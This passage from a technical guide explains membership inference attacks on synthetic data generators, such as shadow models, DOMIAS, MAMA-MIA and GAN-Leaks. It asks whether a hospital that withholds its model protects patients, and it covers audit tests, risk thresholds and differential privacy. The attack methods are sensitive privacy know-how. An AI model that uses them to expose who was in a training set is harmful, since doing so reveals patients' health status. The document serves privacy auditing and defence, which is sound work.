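score(x) = sum over F of w_F × (share of synthetic records matching x on F) / (share of reference records matching x on F)

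Suppose the software chose age band and tumour type as a pair in 48 of the 50 runs. If 0.4% of synthetic patients match the 24-year-old on both, compared with 0.1% of reference patients, the ratio is 4 and the pair adds 48 × 4 = 192 to her score. DOMIAS uses the same kind of ratio, but this score applies it to the combinations that the software is known to copy.

Golob and colleagues attacked three such generators, each trained on 1,000 records of demographic data at an epsilon of 10. They compared MAMA-MIA with a shadow-model attack from the TAPAS toolbox that used 4,000 shadow files.

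| Generator | MAMA-MIA, AUC | Time | Shadow models, AUC | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MST | 0.614 | 14 minutes | 0.599 | 1.8 days |
| PrivBayes | 0.578 | 11 seconds | 0.565 | 6.4 hours |
| Private-GSD | 0.612 | 6 minutes | 0.498 | 8.9 days |

The first two AUCs varied too much between trials to tell them apart. The difference in time matters more to a publisher, because under European data protection law, whether data are anonymous depends partly on the resources an attack requires. DOMIAS, which ignores how the synthetic data were generated, did no better than guessing on the same kind of files.

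MAMA-MIA also won the 2023 SNAKE challenge, in which entrants had to tell whether whole households of at least five people were in a training set of 10,000 records. At an epsilon of 10, it scored 0.79 against MST and 0.71 against PrivBayes, where 0.5 is guessing. The runners-up scored 0.60 and 0.62. These results don't violate the formal guarantee, because an epsilon of 10 permits substantial leakage.

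For these generators, the trained model is little more than a list of marginals and their noisy counts. An attacker can recover most of the list by rerunning the software and estimate the counts from the synthetic file, so naming the method can reveal much of what releasing the model would. Still, in the audit of MST by Annamalai and colleagues, attackers with the model's internals measured far more leakage than attackers who knew only the method. Golob and colleagues note that choosing some of MST's marginals by hand is one defence, since rerunning the software with its default settings will not reveal them.

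### Where reference data come from, and attacks that do without them

All four attacks rely on real records from the same population. Van Breugel and colleagues consider this realistic because a publisher controls its own data but not what an attacker collects elsewhere. Ward and colleagues mention public data sets and paid collection as possible sources. In their main experiments, Golob and colleagues included the training records in the reference data, but MAMA-MIA did about as well without them.

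A real attacker's reference data may come from a somewhat different population. Van Breugel and colleagues simulated a provider that publishes synthetic records of diabetes patients, while the attacker's reference data include people without diabetes. DOMIAS became less effective as the share of people without diabetes rose towards 80%, but with a small or moderate share it still beat the same attack without reference data.

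The insurer is worse off, because most of its applicants do not have cancer. Dividing by the general population's data density would give a high ratio to anyone who resembles a cancer patient, whether or not the hospital trained on her record. An auditor should use held-out patients as reference data, which gives the attacker the best case.

Even published statistics can help an attacker. When van Breugel and colleagues gave the attacker only the mean and standard deviation of median income, one column of the housing table, DOMIAS still did better than attacks that ignored the real population.

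They also write that the synthetic file alone is not enough for membership inference, but the later benchmark does not fully support this. In that benchmark, the plain GAN-Leaks distance, which uses no reference data, matched or beat DOMIAS against most of the nine generators. Golob and colleagues cite work by Guépin, Meeus and colleagues in which other attacks still reach good accuracy without reference data, though always lower than with it.

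Language models write each row of a table as text and can memorise strings of digits, a kind of leakage that comparing densities would miss. Ward describes LevAtt, which needs only the synthetic file. It writes the candidate record as text and counts the fewest single-character changes that would turn it into a synthetic row. For example, 19827314 and 89827314 are one change apart, although they differ by 70 million as numbers. LevAtt identified members almost perfectly for some language-model generators but detected no leakage from CTGAN or TVAE, which do not write text.

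If the hospital publishes linked tables of patients, visits and prescriptions, an attacker can also compare everything known about a person at once. *Finding Connections* does this without reference data, on the grounds that publishers of linked tables seldom release any. Ward constructed examples in which attacks on single tables did no better than guessing, while this attack was nearly perfect.

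A successful attack proves that a synthetic file leaks, but a failed one does not prove that it is safe, so van Breugel and colleagues warn against using DOMIAS as a certificate of privacy. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) concludes that such models preserve privacy. Its tests gave the attacker the synthetic data and sometimes reference data, so the conclusion covers only those attacks and not a release of the model itself.

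## Comparing the scores: what withholding the model removes

Van Breugel and colleagues consider attacks on a published file much more dangerous than attacks that need the generator, because a publisher can prevent the latter by releasing only the file. They add that the file alone will be enough for most research. Ward and colleagues describe file-only release as best practice in healthcare and finance and test only that case. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* leaves out attacks on the model's weights because outsiders seldom have the weights and publishers can easily withhold them.

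*Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (2025) extends the argument to attacks that require knowing the publisher's method, which the publisher can keep secret. If an attack works only on diffusion models, a publisher can also avoid it by using another kind of generator.

The hospital can withhold its model, but how much this protects the 2,000 patients depends on how much evidence of their membership is already in the 10,000 published records.

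### What the attacker loses

The table lists what an attacker loses when the hospital publishes only the file, and the closest replacement the attacker can build from it.

| What the hospital keeps | What the attacker can no longer do | Closest replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator or encoder | Read a score for the record, or rebuild it | A new GAN trained on the file |
| Diffusion or language model | Measure the training loss on the record | A new model of the same kind trained on the file |
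| Generator's weights | Use gradients to find the closest output | The closest published record |
| Control of latent codes | Search for the closest output by repeated calls | The closest published record |
| Live sampling | Draw a million fresh records | A second generator trained on the file |
| Architecture and settings | Train accurate shadow models | Copies of common software |

None of these replacements can reveal more about a patient than the file does. A second generator trained on the file can produce a million records, but it has learned only from the 10,000 that the hospital published. The black-box scores in the MIDST contest of Shafieinejad and colleagues showed that the replacements can still be useful.

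For the last row, the hospital would also have to leave the method out of its documentation.

*Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* raises the main objection, which is that many publishers no longer withhold the model. Between 2018 and 2022, commercial products mostly used the generator to make one data set and then discarded it. Newer products let customers query the model, draw unlimited data sets and request particular kinds of record. The paper concludes that anonymity claims should account for the model as well as a single data set.

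Such a service can also leak information through its quality reports. About half of the leading vendors rely entirely on similarity scores to show that their synthetic data are private, and they give clients these scores for each data set. The vendor calculates the scores from the real training records, so clients receive information that the samples alone might not contain.

Van Breugel and colleagues' argument applies to a hospital that publishes one file and closes the project, but if the hospital keeps the generator on a server for next year's release, attackers can still steal it in a data breach.

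### What each level of access was worth on faces

Chen and colleagues ran attacks at four levels of access against generators trained on 20,000 celebrity faces. The table gives the AUCs. The first three columns are for the calibrated GAN-Leaks attack, and the last is for LOGAN's discriminator attack or, for the VAE, the reconstruction attack.

| Generator | Samples only | Input access | Weights | Full model |
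|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| WGANGP | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| DCGAN | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| VAEGAN | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| VAE | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

For PGGAN, deleting the discriminator, which users don't need, lowers the AUC from 0.91 to 0.68. Withholding the weights as well lowers it to 0.54, so most of the protection comes from deleting the discriminator.

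Deleting the VAE's encoder does not weaken the attack. An attacker with only the decoder scored 0.94, higher than the attack that used both parts, and an attacker with the full VAE could run the decoder attack too. VAEGAN follows the same pattern. Chen and colleagues explain that both models train on a reconstruction error, which pushes the generator to reproduce every training record. A hospital with a VAE has to withhold the decoder, and even then an interface that accepts latent codes would give attackers an AUC of 0.73.

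The attacker with the weights scored higher than the attacker with only samples partly because of better calibration, since only the former had a reference generator with the same architecture as the target. For PGGAN, the gap between their scores was 0.06 before calibration and 0.14 after. Chen and colleagues did not test an attacker who has only samples but knows the architecture. If the hospital publishes its architecture, it should test that attack itself, because the 0.54 may understate the risk.

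Chen and colleagues report only AUCs for these attacks, so the table does not show how many people each attack identifies with confidence.

### When the samples already reveal the members

The face generators above were trained on 20,000 images. With fewer images, the samples alone were enough for the attack to succeed. The next table shows the uncalibrated attack on PGGAN for different training sets.

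| Training images | Samples only | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 64 to 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1,024 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2,048 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 4,096 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 20,000 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Withholding the weights made no difference to this attack up to about 1,000 images, because the generator's ordinary output already contained close copies of the training faces.

The health records match the hospital's case more closely. Chen and colleagues trained WGANGP and MedGAN on different numbers of intensive-care patients. These scores are calibrated, except for the discriminator's.

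| Generator | Patients | Samples only | Weights | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGANGP | 512 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| WGANGP | 2,048 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| WGANGP | 8,192 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| MedGAN | 512 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| MedGAN | 2,048 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| MedGAN | 8,192 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

At 2,048 patients, withholding the whole MedGAN lowers the AUC from 0.90 to 0.53, which is close to guessing. For WGANGP, the AUC falls only from 1.00 to 0.84, and withholding the weights in addition to the discriminator makes almost no difference. If one hospital used MedGAN and another used WGANGP, with the same number of patients and the same release policy, only the second would publish a file that exposes many of its patients.

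Both discriminators had memorised much of their training data at 2,048 patients, but only WGANGP's generator passed much of that on to its output.

Access to the weights also added little on location data. Chen and colleagues trained WGANGP on the check-ins of Instagram users in New York, and the weight-access attack's AUC was never more than 0.02 above that of the sample-based attack. With 10,000 users, the discriminator attack still had an AUC of 0.93, while the other two scored 0.56 and 0.57.

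Chen and colleagues conclude that with fewer than 10,000 training records, membership is highly likely to leak once a publisher releases the model or even just its samples. The MedGAN results are an exception to the claim about samples. The sample-based scores may also be somewhat high for a hospital with a fixed file, because the settings list 20,000 samples for every sample-based attack, which is ten times the hospital's training set and twice its planned file.

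More training data protects a published synthetic file sooner than it protects the model. Hilprecht and colleagues trained VAEs on 6,000, 12,000 and 24,000 handwritten digits. On single records, where guessing scores 50%, the Monte Carlo attack, which uses only samples, fell from 60% to 57% and then 51%. The reconstruction attack, which needs the full VAE, fell from 70% to 62% and then 57%. The gap between the attacks at 24,000 digits was much larger for groups of 100 records, where Monte Carlo picked the right group 57.5% of the time and the reconstruction attack 98.5%.

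Withholding the model therefore helps most with medium or large training sets, where the model still leaks membership information but the samples leak hardly any. With a few hundred records, the samples alone may already leak most of it.

### How the number of samples changes the attack

Live sampling matters because some evidence is too weak to show up in a small file. Suppose the hospital's generator has slightly overfitted, so that each synthetic patient has a probability of 0.00002 of being close to a given member and 0.00001 of being close to a given non-member. The attacker counts the synthetic patients near each candidate. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for the number of rare events. The AUC is the probability that a member's count is higher than a non-member's, with ties counted as half.

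| Synthetic records | Average count, member | Average count, non-member | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.54 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 10 | 0.97 |

With 10,000 synthetic records, most members and most non-members have no synthetic patient nearby, so the attacker usually can't tell them apart. If the insurer flags everyone on its list of 100,000 who has at least one nearby, it names about 360 of the 2,000 patients and 9,300 other people. With a million synthetic records, it can flag everyone who has at least 21 nearby. It then names about 880 patients and 160 other people, so 85% of the names are correct.

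Every row uses the same generator. Five yearly files of 10,000 records would move the hospital from the first row to the second.

Limiting the number of samples protects members much less when overfitting is severe. If each synthetic patient had a 0.001 probability of being close to a given member's record, a file of 10,000 would contain about ten near copies of that record. This is probably what happened in the small face data sets.

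The calculation also assumes that all non-members are alike, but common kinds of patient have more synthetic neighbours than rare ones. With more samples, an attacker can measure those differences more precisely but cannot remove them, so without reference data real attacks stop improving well below an AUC of 1.

Hilprecht and colleagues attacked a VAE trained on 6,000 digits, using between 3,000 and a million generated samples. The smaller the radius, the more samples the attack needed before it stopped improving. With the radius at the 10% percentile of all distances, accuracy was already at its best with 3,000 samples. At the 1% percentile it levelled off at 10,000, and at the 0.1% percentile it was still rising at a million. Under the median rule, single-record accuracy stayed at about 60% when they went from one million samples to ten million.

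Chen and colleagues varied the number of samples drawn from the PGGAN trained on 20,000 faces. The table gives AUCs.

| Samples | LOGAN, substitute discriminator | Monte Carlo | GAN-Leaks, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 2,048 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 8,192 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 20,000 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 100,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Increasing the number of samples from about 8,000 to 100,000 raised the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.03. Even with 100,000 samples, no attack matched the 0.58 from input access or the 0.68 from weights. For this generator, a sampling service capped at 100,000 records would have leaked little more than a released file does. But this generator had ten times as much training data as the hospital's generator, and Chen and colleagues did not repeat the test on a small training set, where there would be more leakage to detect.

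In Van Breugel and colleagues' tests on housing data, all four versions of their attack improved with more synthetic records, with or without reference data, because the attacker could estimate the generator's distribution more accurately. They therefore advise publishers to limit the number of records as well as withhold the model. They also consider an attacker with unlimited samples unrealistic, since a publisher may not offer live sampling or may charge for it, although an insurer could probably afford the fee.

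### A sampling service compared with a published file

*Synthetic is all you need* (Guépin, Meeus and colleagues, 2023) compares the two forms of release directly. The attacker knows the publisher's software but has no real records for training shadow models, and therefore trains them on synthetic records.

If the publisher runs a sampling service, the attacker draws 20,000 synthetic records from it. If the publisher has released only a file of 1,000 records, the attacker trains a new generator on the file and draws records from that. The attacker uses these records to build 2,000 training sets of 1,000 records each, adds the target person's record to half of them, and trains shadow models and a classifier much as Stadler and colleagues did. The attacker then applies the classifier to 1,000 of the publisher's synthetic records.

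Guépin and colleagues tested this on census data from the UK and the US. They generated the synthetic data with a Bayesian network and with Synthpop, which builds records from decision trees. They attacked the ten people in each table who were furthest from their nearest neighbours, so the results describe only unusual people. They used two kinds of classifier, one based on counts of synthetic records that share some of the target's values, and the other a neural network that takes the synthetic records themselves as input. The baseline for both is the 50% that guessing would score.

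| What the attacker has | Accuracy, counts | Accuracy, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Published file and real reference data | 77.1% | 71.8% |
| Sampling service | 65.5% | 63.3% |
| Published file only | 62.8% | 60.2% |

Replacing the sampling service with a file lowered the accuracy by only about three points. Real reference data made a bigger difference. An attacker with the file and reference data did better than one with the sampling service and no real data, and the hospital can't control who collects data on similar patients.

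The three-point gap probably understates what a sampling service can reveal. The classifier receives only 1,000 synthetic records, even when the attacker could draw many more. The attacker can use the extra samples to build shadow models, but they add no evidence about the target. This may be why accuracy hardly changed when Guépin and colleagues increased the number of samples from 5,000 to 100,000. They suggested combining the classifier's answers on many separate batches of samples but did not test this.

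Both attackers have a further handicap, which Guépin and colleagues call double counting. If the woman was in the hospital's training set, the synthetic records already carry traces of her, so the shadow sets "without her" contain some of those traces too. The classifier then learns to recognise a smaller difference than the one it has to find. When they built the shadow sets from a generator that had never trained on the target, accuracy rose to 85.8% with counts and 81.2% with the neural network, higher than with real reference data.

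No real attacker can do this, because it requires knowing the answer in advance. Still, it suggests that better attacks using only synthetic data could beat today's attacks that use reference data. An attacker could try removing the synthetic records closest to the target before building the shadow sets, although this could distort the shadow sets.

### Whether releasing only samples strengthens a formal guarantee

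The scores so far come from particular attacks, and a better attack could raise them. A mathematical guarantee would cover all attacks. Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2022), in *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples*, proved that under some assumptions a GAN's samples have a weak form of differential privacy even if the developer adds no noise in training. Besides epsilon, the guarantee has a number called delta, which is roughly the probability that the protection fails. If a GAN trains on m records and releases n samples, delta grows in proportion to n/m.

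For the hospital, n/m is 10,000/2,000, or 5. A delta is only meaningful well below 1, so unless the constant in the formula is tiny, the theorem gives these patients no useful guarantee. Lin and colleagues also bound the attacker's AUC, with a margin that shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/4). The hospital would need 16 times as many patients to halve that margin.

A hospital that trains a model with differential privacy has a guarantee for the whole model, which also covers anything computed from it, including the samples. If the samples had a stronger guarantee than the model, an effect researchers call privacy amplification, the hospital could withhold the model and add less noise.

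*Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data* (Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues, 2025) studies how withholding the model affects privacy in linear regression, which is simple enough to analyse exactly. The generator multiplies a latent code of d numbers by a table of parameters. The developer protects the parameters by adding Gaussian noise to each one.

If the attacker can choose the latent code, withholding the model may add no protection. Suppose the generator has 100 parameters and produces one number, and the woman's record changes only the first parameter. The attacker sends a code with a 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else. The generator returns the first parameter with its noise, which reveals as much about her as all 100 parameters would. A hospital that lets users set the latent code should therefore rely only on the guarantee for the full model.

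If the code is random and hidden, the output mixes all 100 parameters in unknown proportions. Changing one parameter then slightly alters the output's spread but no longer moves the output in a predictable direction. For a single released number, the analysis suggests the privacy loss is about 1/(2d) of the loss from releasing the model, or 0.5% here. Privacy loss in this work is a Rényi divergence, which measures how much the output distribution changes when one training record changes.

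For l records with n columns each and a latent code of d numbers, the fraction is about nl/(2(d − n)). With 10,000 records of 20 columns, the hospital would benefit only if the latent code had more than 100,000 numbers, and many generators use about 100.

Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues showed in *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* (2026) that the benefit of withholding the model can persist however many samples are released, because different parameters can produce samples with the same distribution. For example, a linear generator with parameters 3 and 4 produces numbers with a variance of 3² + 4² = 25, and so does one with parameters 5 and 0. Even an attacker with infinitely many samples learns only the variance and cannot tell which generator produced them.

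For small changes in the parameters, the new theorem bounds the privacy loss from unlimited samples as a fraction of the loss from releasing the model:

fraction ≤ 2R² / (2R² + d − 1)

R is the length of the parameter vector before the developer adds noise, measured in units of the noise's standard deviation. The table uses d = 100, so the noise vector has a length of about 10.

| R | Parameters compared with the noise | Largest possible fraction |
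|---|---|---|
| 1 | A tenth as large | 2% |
| 10 | Equally large | 67% |
| 100 | Ten times as large | 99.5% |

Withholding the model adds the most privacy when the noise is much larger than the generator's learned parameters, but such a generator would produce poor data. When the parameters are much larger than the noise, as a useful generator requires, the theorem's bound on privacy loss is almost as high as the bound for releasing the model. Pierquin and colleagues also proved that without a limit on the size of the parameters, releasing unlimited samples has no better worst-case guarantee than releasing the model. Developers can limit the parameters by clipping them, as developers of some differentially private GANs already do.

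To test whether the effect extends to neural networks, small VAEs were trained with differential privacy on data with three yes-or-no columns, and their output was attacked with 3,000 shadow models. The attack's AUC rose with the number of samples but soon levelled off, at a lower value when the latent code was longer. This matches the linear theory but does not give a guarantee for VAEs, so the hospital should calculate its epsilon as if it were going to publish the model.

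The much larger benefit that some audits seem to show may be overstated, because an audit gives only a lower bound on leakage. Annamalai and colleagues measured substantial leakage from the MST model and none from its synthetic data, but they describe the common attacks on synthetic data as severely limited in power. The lack of measured leakage from the synthetic data may therefore be due more to weak attacks than to safe data.

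Withholding the model also does not hide mistakes in the software. Annamalai and colleagues list seven violations of the promised guarantee in the programs they audited, five of which they found without access to the model. Four of those five were the same mistake in reading column details that Stadler and colleagues had found.

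## Choosing what to publish and protecting a model that must be shared

By default, the hospital should publish one file of synthetic records, if the tests show that the file is fit to publish, and delete the generator and discriminator. It should share a model only if it trained that model with differential privacy.

### Which tests to run

Each form of release needs the tests in its own row and in every row above it.

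| What the hospital releases | Tests to add |
|---|---|
| One fixed file | Gen-LRA, DOMIAS, Monte Carlo and the plain distance to the closest record, on a file of the planned size; shadow models for the most unusual patients; MAMA-MIA if the generator works from marginals; LevAtt if it is a language model |
| A sampling service | The same attacks, with as many records as one customer could collect |
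| An interface that accepts latent codes | The GAN-Leaks search through latent codes |
| The generator's weights | The GAN-Leaks search with gradients, with and without calibration; for a diffusion or language model, the training loss; the co-membership attack if patients have several records |
| The full model | The discriminator's scores for a GAN, the reconstruction error for a VAE |

A hospital that plans to release only a synthetic data file should still run the tests in the last two rows once. The results show what a thief would gain from the model, and therefore how carefully the hospital has to guard or delete it.

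The tests can lead to different decisions for generators trained on the same number of patients. Chen and colleagues found that MedGAN's samples revealed little, and a hospital with a similar result could consider publishing the file but not the full model. A hospital with a result like WGANGP's should change the generator, because withholding the model would not make the file safer.

### The score that should stop a release

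Hafner and Sun (2024) write in *Empirical Privacy Evaluations of Generative and Predictive Machine Learning Models* that there is no standard framework for evaluating private generators. The hospital therefore has to set its own limit, and should do so before it sees any scores. Ward and colleagues formalise this in Synth-MIA as a "privacy hypothesis", a bound fixed in advance that the measured risk must stay below.

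One way to set the bound is to decide how often an attacker's accusations may be right. The odds that a person named by the insurer really is a patient are

(true positive rate / false positive rate) × (patients on the list / other people on the list)

The insurer's list has 2,000 patients and 98,000 other people, so the second factor is 1/49. If the hospital wants at most 10% of the names to be correct, the odds can be at most 1 to 9, so the ratio of the two rates can be at most 49/9, or about 5.4. The 10% limit is a judgement about acceptable harm. A hospital with HIV patients might choose 4%, which lowers the permitted ratio to about 2.

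With 2,000 held-out patients, the hospital can measure the ratio reasonably well at a false positive rate of 1%, which corresponds to 20 false positives. At 0.1% there are only two, so the ratio is only a warning sign. The limit is strict enough that a typical file in the benchmark of Ward and colleagues would have failed it. Gen-LRA's average rates there give a ratio of 5.6 at 1% and 31 at 0.1%.

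Chance also affects the ratio. Suppose 60 of the 2,000 members and 20 of the 2,000 non-members score above the threshold. The measured ratio is 3, which is under the limit, but the 95% confidence intervals run up to 3.8% for members and down to 0.6% for non-members. The true ratio could therefore be above 6, so the hospital has not shown that it is under the limit. It can narrow the range by repeating the whole exercise with other random splits of its archive, but that tests the training procedure rather than the one model it has.

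### Testing the patients most at risk

An average can hide a high risk to one patient, such as the 24-year-old with the rare tumour, so the hospital also needs a test for individuals. Shadow models provide one, but the computing time grows quickly. Hafner and Sun give the total time as N × (T × training time + attack time), where N is the number of patients tested and T is the number of shadow models for each. With 100 shadow models per patient and a generator that trains in one minute, testing all 2,000 patients would take 200,000 training runs, or 139 days of training on one machine. Testing 50 patients would take three and a half days.

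The 50 patients are hard to choose. A record that the model reproduces badly may be hard to reproduce whether or not it was in the training set. Hafner and Sun point out that what matters is the difference between a model trained with the record and one trained without it, which nobody knows before running the test. The hospital should therefore pick patients in several ways, such as by rare category, by extreme value and by distance from other patients, and add some at random.

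If a patient fails the test, the hospital can leave her out of the training set, as the ICO's advice on outliers allows. Another patient then becomes the most unusual, so the hospital has to repeat the test on the new generator.

Stadler and colleagues suggest comparing the result with those for other ways of publishing. An attacker who holds the real file always knows who is in it, so their advantage is 100 points. The "privacy gain" from publishing synthetic data is 100 minus the attacker's advantage on the synthetic file. They calculated the same figure for traditional anonymisation, such as merging rare categories, and found that synthetic data did not offer a better trade-off between privacy and usefulness. If no generator passes, the hospital can still consider an anonymised table with fewer columns.

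A failed attack gives only a lower bound on a file's leakage, so it does not prove that the file is private. A later attack may raise the bound, as DOMIAS did. The hospital cannot recall a file that people have downloaded, so it should keep the measured leakage below its limit by some margin and rerun the tests when new attacks appear, at least before publishing another file.

### How many rows to publish

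Publishing more synthetic rows helps the attacker, and it helps honest users less than one might expect. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the share of patients who have a certain tumour, and the true share is 5%. An estimate from the 2,000 real records has a standard error of 0.49 percentage points. A perfect generator would reproduce that error, and sampling the synthetic file adds more. With m synthetic rows, the total standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 × (1/2,000 + 1/m)).

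| Synthetic rows | Total standard error |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.69 points |
| 4,000 | 0.60 points |
| 10,000 | 0.53 points |
| Unlimited | 0.49 points |

Going from 4,000 rows to 10,000 improves the estimate by less than 0.1 points. Van Breugel and colleagues leave the number of rows to the publisher because it depends on the use, and suggest using the attack score as a guide. The hospital could test files of 2,000, 4,000 and 10,000 rows and publish the smallest one that serves its users. If it plans to publish every year, it should test the combined files or publish the same file again.

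Van Breugel and colleagues also mention removing samples that the generator has probably overfitted. This is sensible, but a filter that deletes every synthetic patient close to a real one could leave an empty gap around each member, which an attacker might learn to look for. The hospital should test the filtered file by attacking it rather than assume that filtering worked.

### Whether to name the algorithm

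Users have good reason to ask how the hospital made the file, because Stadler and colleagues found that nobody can predict which patterns a synthetic data set will preserve. A researcher who knows that the generator drew every column independently will not trust a correlation in its output. But naming the method also helps an attacker who trains shadow models.

The hospital can settle this by testing the file against an attacker who knows the method and settings. If the file passes, naming the method gives an attacker no information beyond what the test assumed. If it passes only against attackers who don't know the method, the protection depends on every former employee keeping quiet, and the hospital should choose another generator or a smaller file. With a differentially private generator there is little to decide, because the guarantee already assumes that the attacker knows the algorithm.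 The hospital should publish that method with its epsilon so that others can check the claim.

### The dispute over secrecy

The first objection to relying on a hidden model is that there may be many copies of it. Training software saves checkpoints, cloud services make backups, and a contractor who built the generator may keep it on a laptop. Hayes and colleagues based their full-model attack on this kind of leak. Deleting the model works only if the hospital finds every copy.

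Keeping the model secret also makes scientific findings harder to check. Someone who suspects that a finding is an accident of one synthetic file can't use the model to generate a second file and see whether the finding holds.

A third objection is that withholding a model does not guarantee that the synthetic data it generated is private. Pierquin and colleagues prove that withholding adds protection, but only for linear generators with noise in their parameters. An ordinary GAN trained by a hospital is not linear and has no such noise.

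Van Breugel and colleagues, among others, reply that most users lose almost nothing when the model is kept secret, because they only want rows to analyse. For the few who need more, the hospital can run their analyses on the real records. A researcher develops the code on the synthetic file and sends it in, and the hospital runs it and returns the result after checking that it doesn't reveal anyone's information.

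The reply is a convincing argument for withholding the model but a weak one for skipping the other tests. The hospital should withhold the model, because doing so takes little effort and prevents the strongest attacks. It should also delete the model after generating the synthetic file and finishing the audit, because a deleted model cannot leak. The file still has to pass the other tests, even if the model is never released.

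Data protection authorities give the hospital reason to assess the file and the model separately. The ICO's question is about the synthetic records, while the EDPB secretariat's slides are about claims that a model is anonymous. A good result for the file therefore does not show whether a generator on the hospital's server is anonymous. Unless the model passes its own tests, the hospital should protect it as it protects the patient records.

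### Protecting a shared model without adding noise

Some hospitals will have to share a model, for example because a partner needs to generate synthetic patients with a particular diagnosis. For a GAN, the first step is to remove the discriminator from the shared files. Removing the encoder from a VAE does not prevent a strong attack, because the attacker needs only the decoder.

Training on more records is the most dependable of the remaining measures, but it takes fewer records to protect the synthetic data than to protect the model's weights. If a hospital pools its patients' records with those of other hospitals, it may have synthetic data that is safe to publish while the weights still reveal whose records were used in training.

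Stopping training earlier can also help. Hayes and colleagues suggest stopping when the samples look good and the discriminator attack still scores low. Against their hybrid model on CIFAR-10, the attack scored low for about 250 epochs. But GANs need hundreds of epochs to produce good images, and attack accuracy rises with image quality, so there may be no point when both quality and privacy are acceptable. A hospital that tries this should save a version of the model every 25 epochs or so, choose one using half of its held-out patients and run the final test on the other half. If it used the same patients for both, it would tend to pick a version that looked safe by chance.

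Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual records. Hayes and colleagues applied it to every layer of the discriminator with a probability of 0.5. They also tried weight normalisation, which separates the length of each weight vector from its direction. The table shows how much better than guessing the full-model attack did on two sets of face photographs.

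| Defence | Ten most photographed people | 500 most photographed people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 points | 52 points |
| Weight normalisation | 88 points | 46 points |
| Dropout | 70 points | 23 points |

The attack that scored 52 points above guessing was probably nearly perfect, because Hayes and colleagues report that it stays close to 100% for every training set size. Guessing would then score about 48%, and with dropout the attack would score about 71%. Dropout slowed training considerably, and weight normalisation often made training unstable.

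Hilprecht and colleagues tested dropout on VAEs trained on 6,000 handwritten digits. Their standard model already switched off 10% of the units in both the encoder and the decoder.

| Units switched off | Monte Carlo, single record | Monte Carlo, group of 100 | Reconstruction, single record | Reconstruction, group of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | Nearly 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30% | 53% | 79% | 58% | 97% |
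| 50% | 51% | 65% | 54% | 86% |

At 50% dropout, both attacks were close to guessing on single records, but the reconstruction attack still identified a group of 100 members 86% of the time because the model had retained a little about many people. The images also became blurrier as dropout increased. The Monte Carlo attack needs samples close to real records, so some of its decline may reflect worse images. A hospital should compare defences at equal data quality, or it may credit a defence for protection that came from making the data useless.

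Some generators have a setting for this trade-off. ADS-GAN adds a term to its training objective that pushes generated records away from the training records. When van Breugel and colleagues increased the weight of this term, DOMIAS became less accurate, and the data at first improved because the generator overfitted less. Beyond a certain point, the data became much worse. Before turning to stronger measures, the hospital should look for a weight that makes the attack less accurate without making the data worse.

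### How noise in training gives a guarantee

None of these measures limits what a future attack could achieve. Differential privacy does. A training procedure M has the guarantee (ε, δ) if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

Let S be all the models that would make the insurer say "member" about a particular woman. The formula then limits the attack directly:

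true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

The ratio that determines whether the insurer's accusations are believable is therefore at most about e^ε, whatever attack the insurer uses. The table shows these limits when δ is small enough to ignore. The accuracy column uses Hafner and Sun's formula, e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

| Epsilon | Highest ratio of true to false positive rate | Highest accuracy on a balanced test | Most names on the insurer's list that could be correct |
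|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 5.3% |
| 1.7 | 5.5 | 85% | 10% |
| 4 | 55 | 98% | 53% |
| 10 | 22,000 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |

A hospital with the 10% limit above would need an epsilon of about 1.7. At an epsilon of 10, the guarantee by itself rules out almost nothing.

Developers usually train a neural network with this guarantee using differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each training step, the developer does the following:

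1. Pick a random batch of patients and calculate each patient's gradient separately, that is, the change in the parameters that her record calls for.
2. Shorten any gradient longer than a fixed length C to exactly C.
3. Add up the gradients, then add Gaussian noise in proportion to C.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the parameters.

Suppose C is 1 and the gradient from the record of the woman with the rare tumour has a length of 8. The developer divides the gradient by 8, so her record can change the sum by at most 1, and the noise hides a change of that size. The privacy loss accumulates over the training steps, and an accounting method converts the total into an epsilon. In a GAN, only the discriminator receives real records, so only its updates need noise.

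The guarantee covers the samples because the hospital generates them from the model without using the patients' records again. For fixed latent codes, each possible file corresponds to the set of models that would produce it, and the formula limits the probability of every such set. The limit also holds when the codes are random, and for any number of rows. The same argument applies to the weights and the discriminator if the noise was added to the discriminator's updates.

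Adding noise to the output of an ordinary generator is a poor substitute. Pierquin and colleagues explain that the privacy loss would grow with every published row and that the approach would need unrealistic assumptions about the data. They also say they know of no successful use of it.

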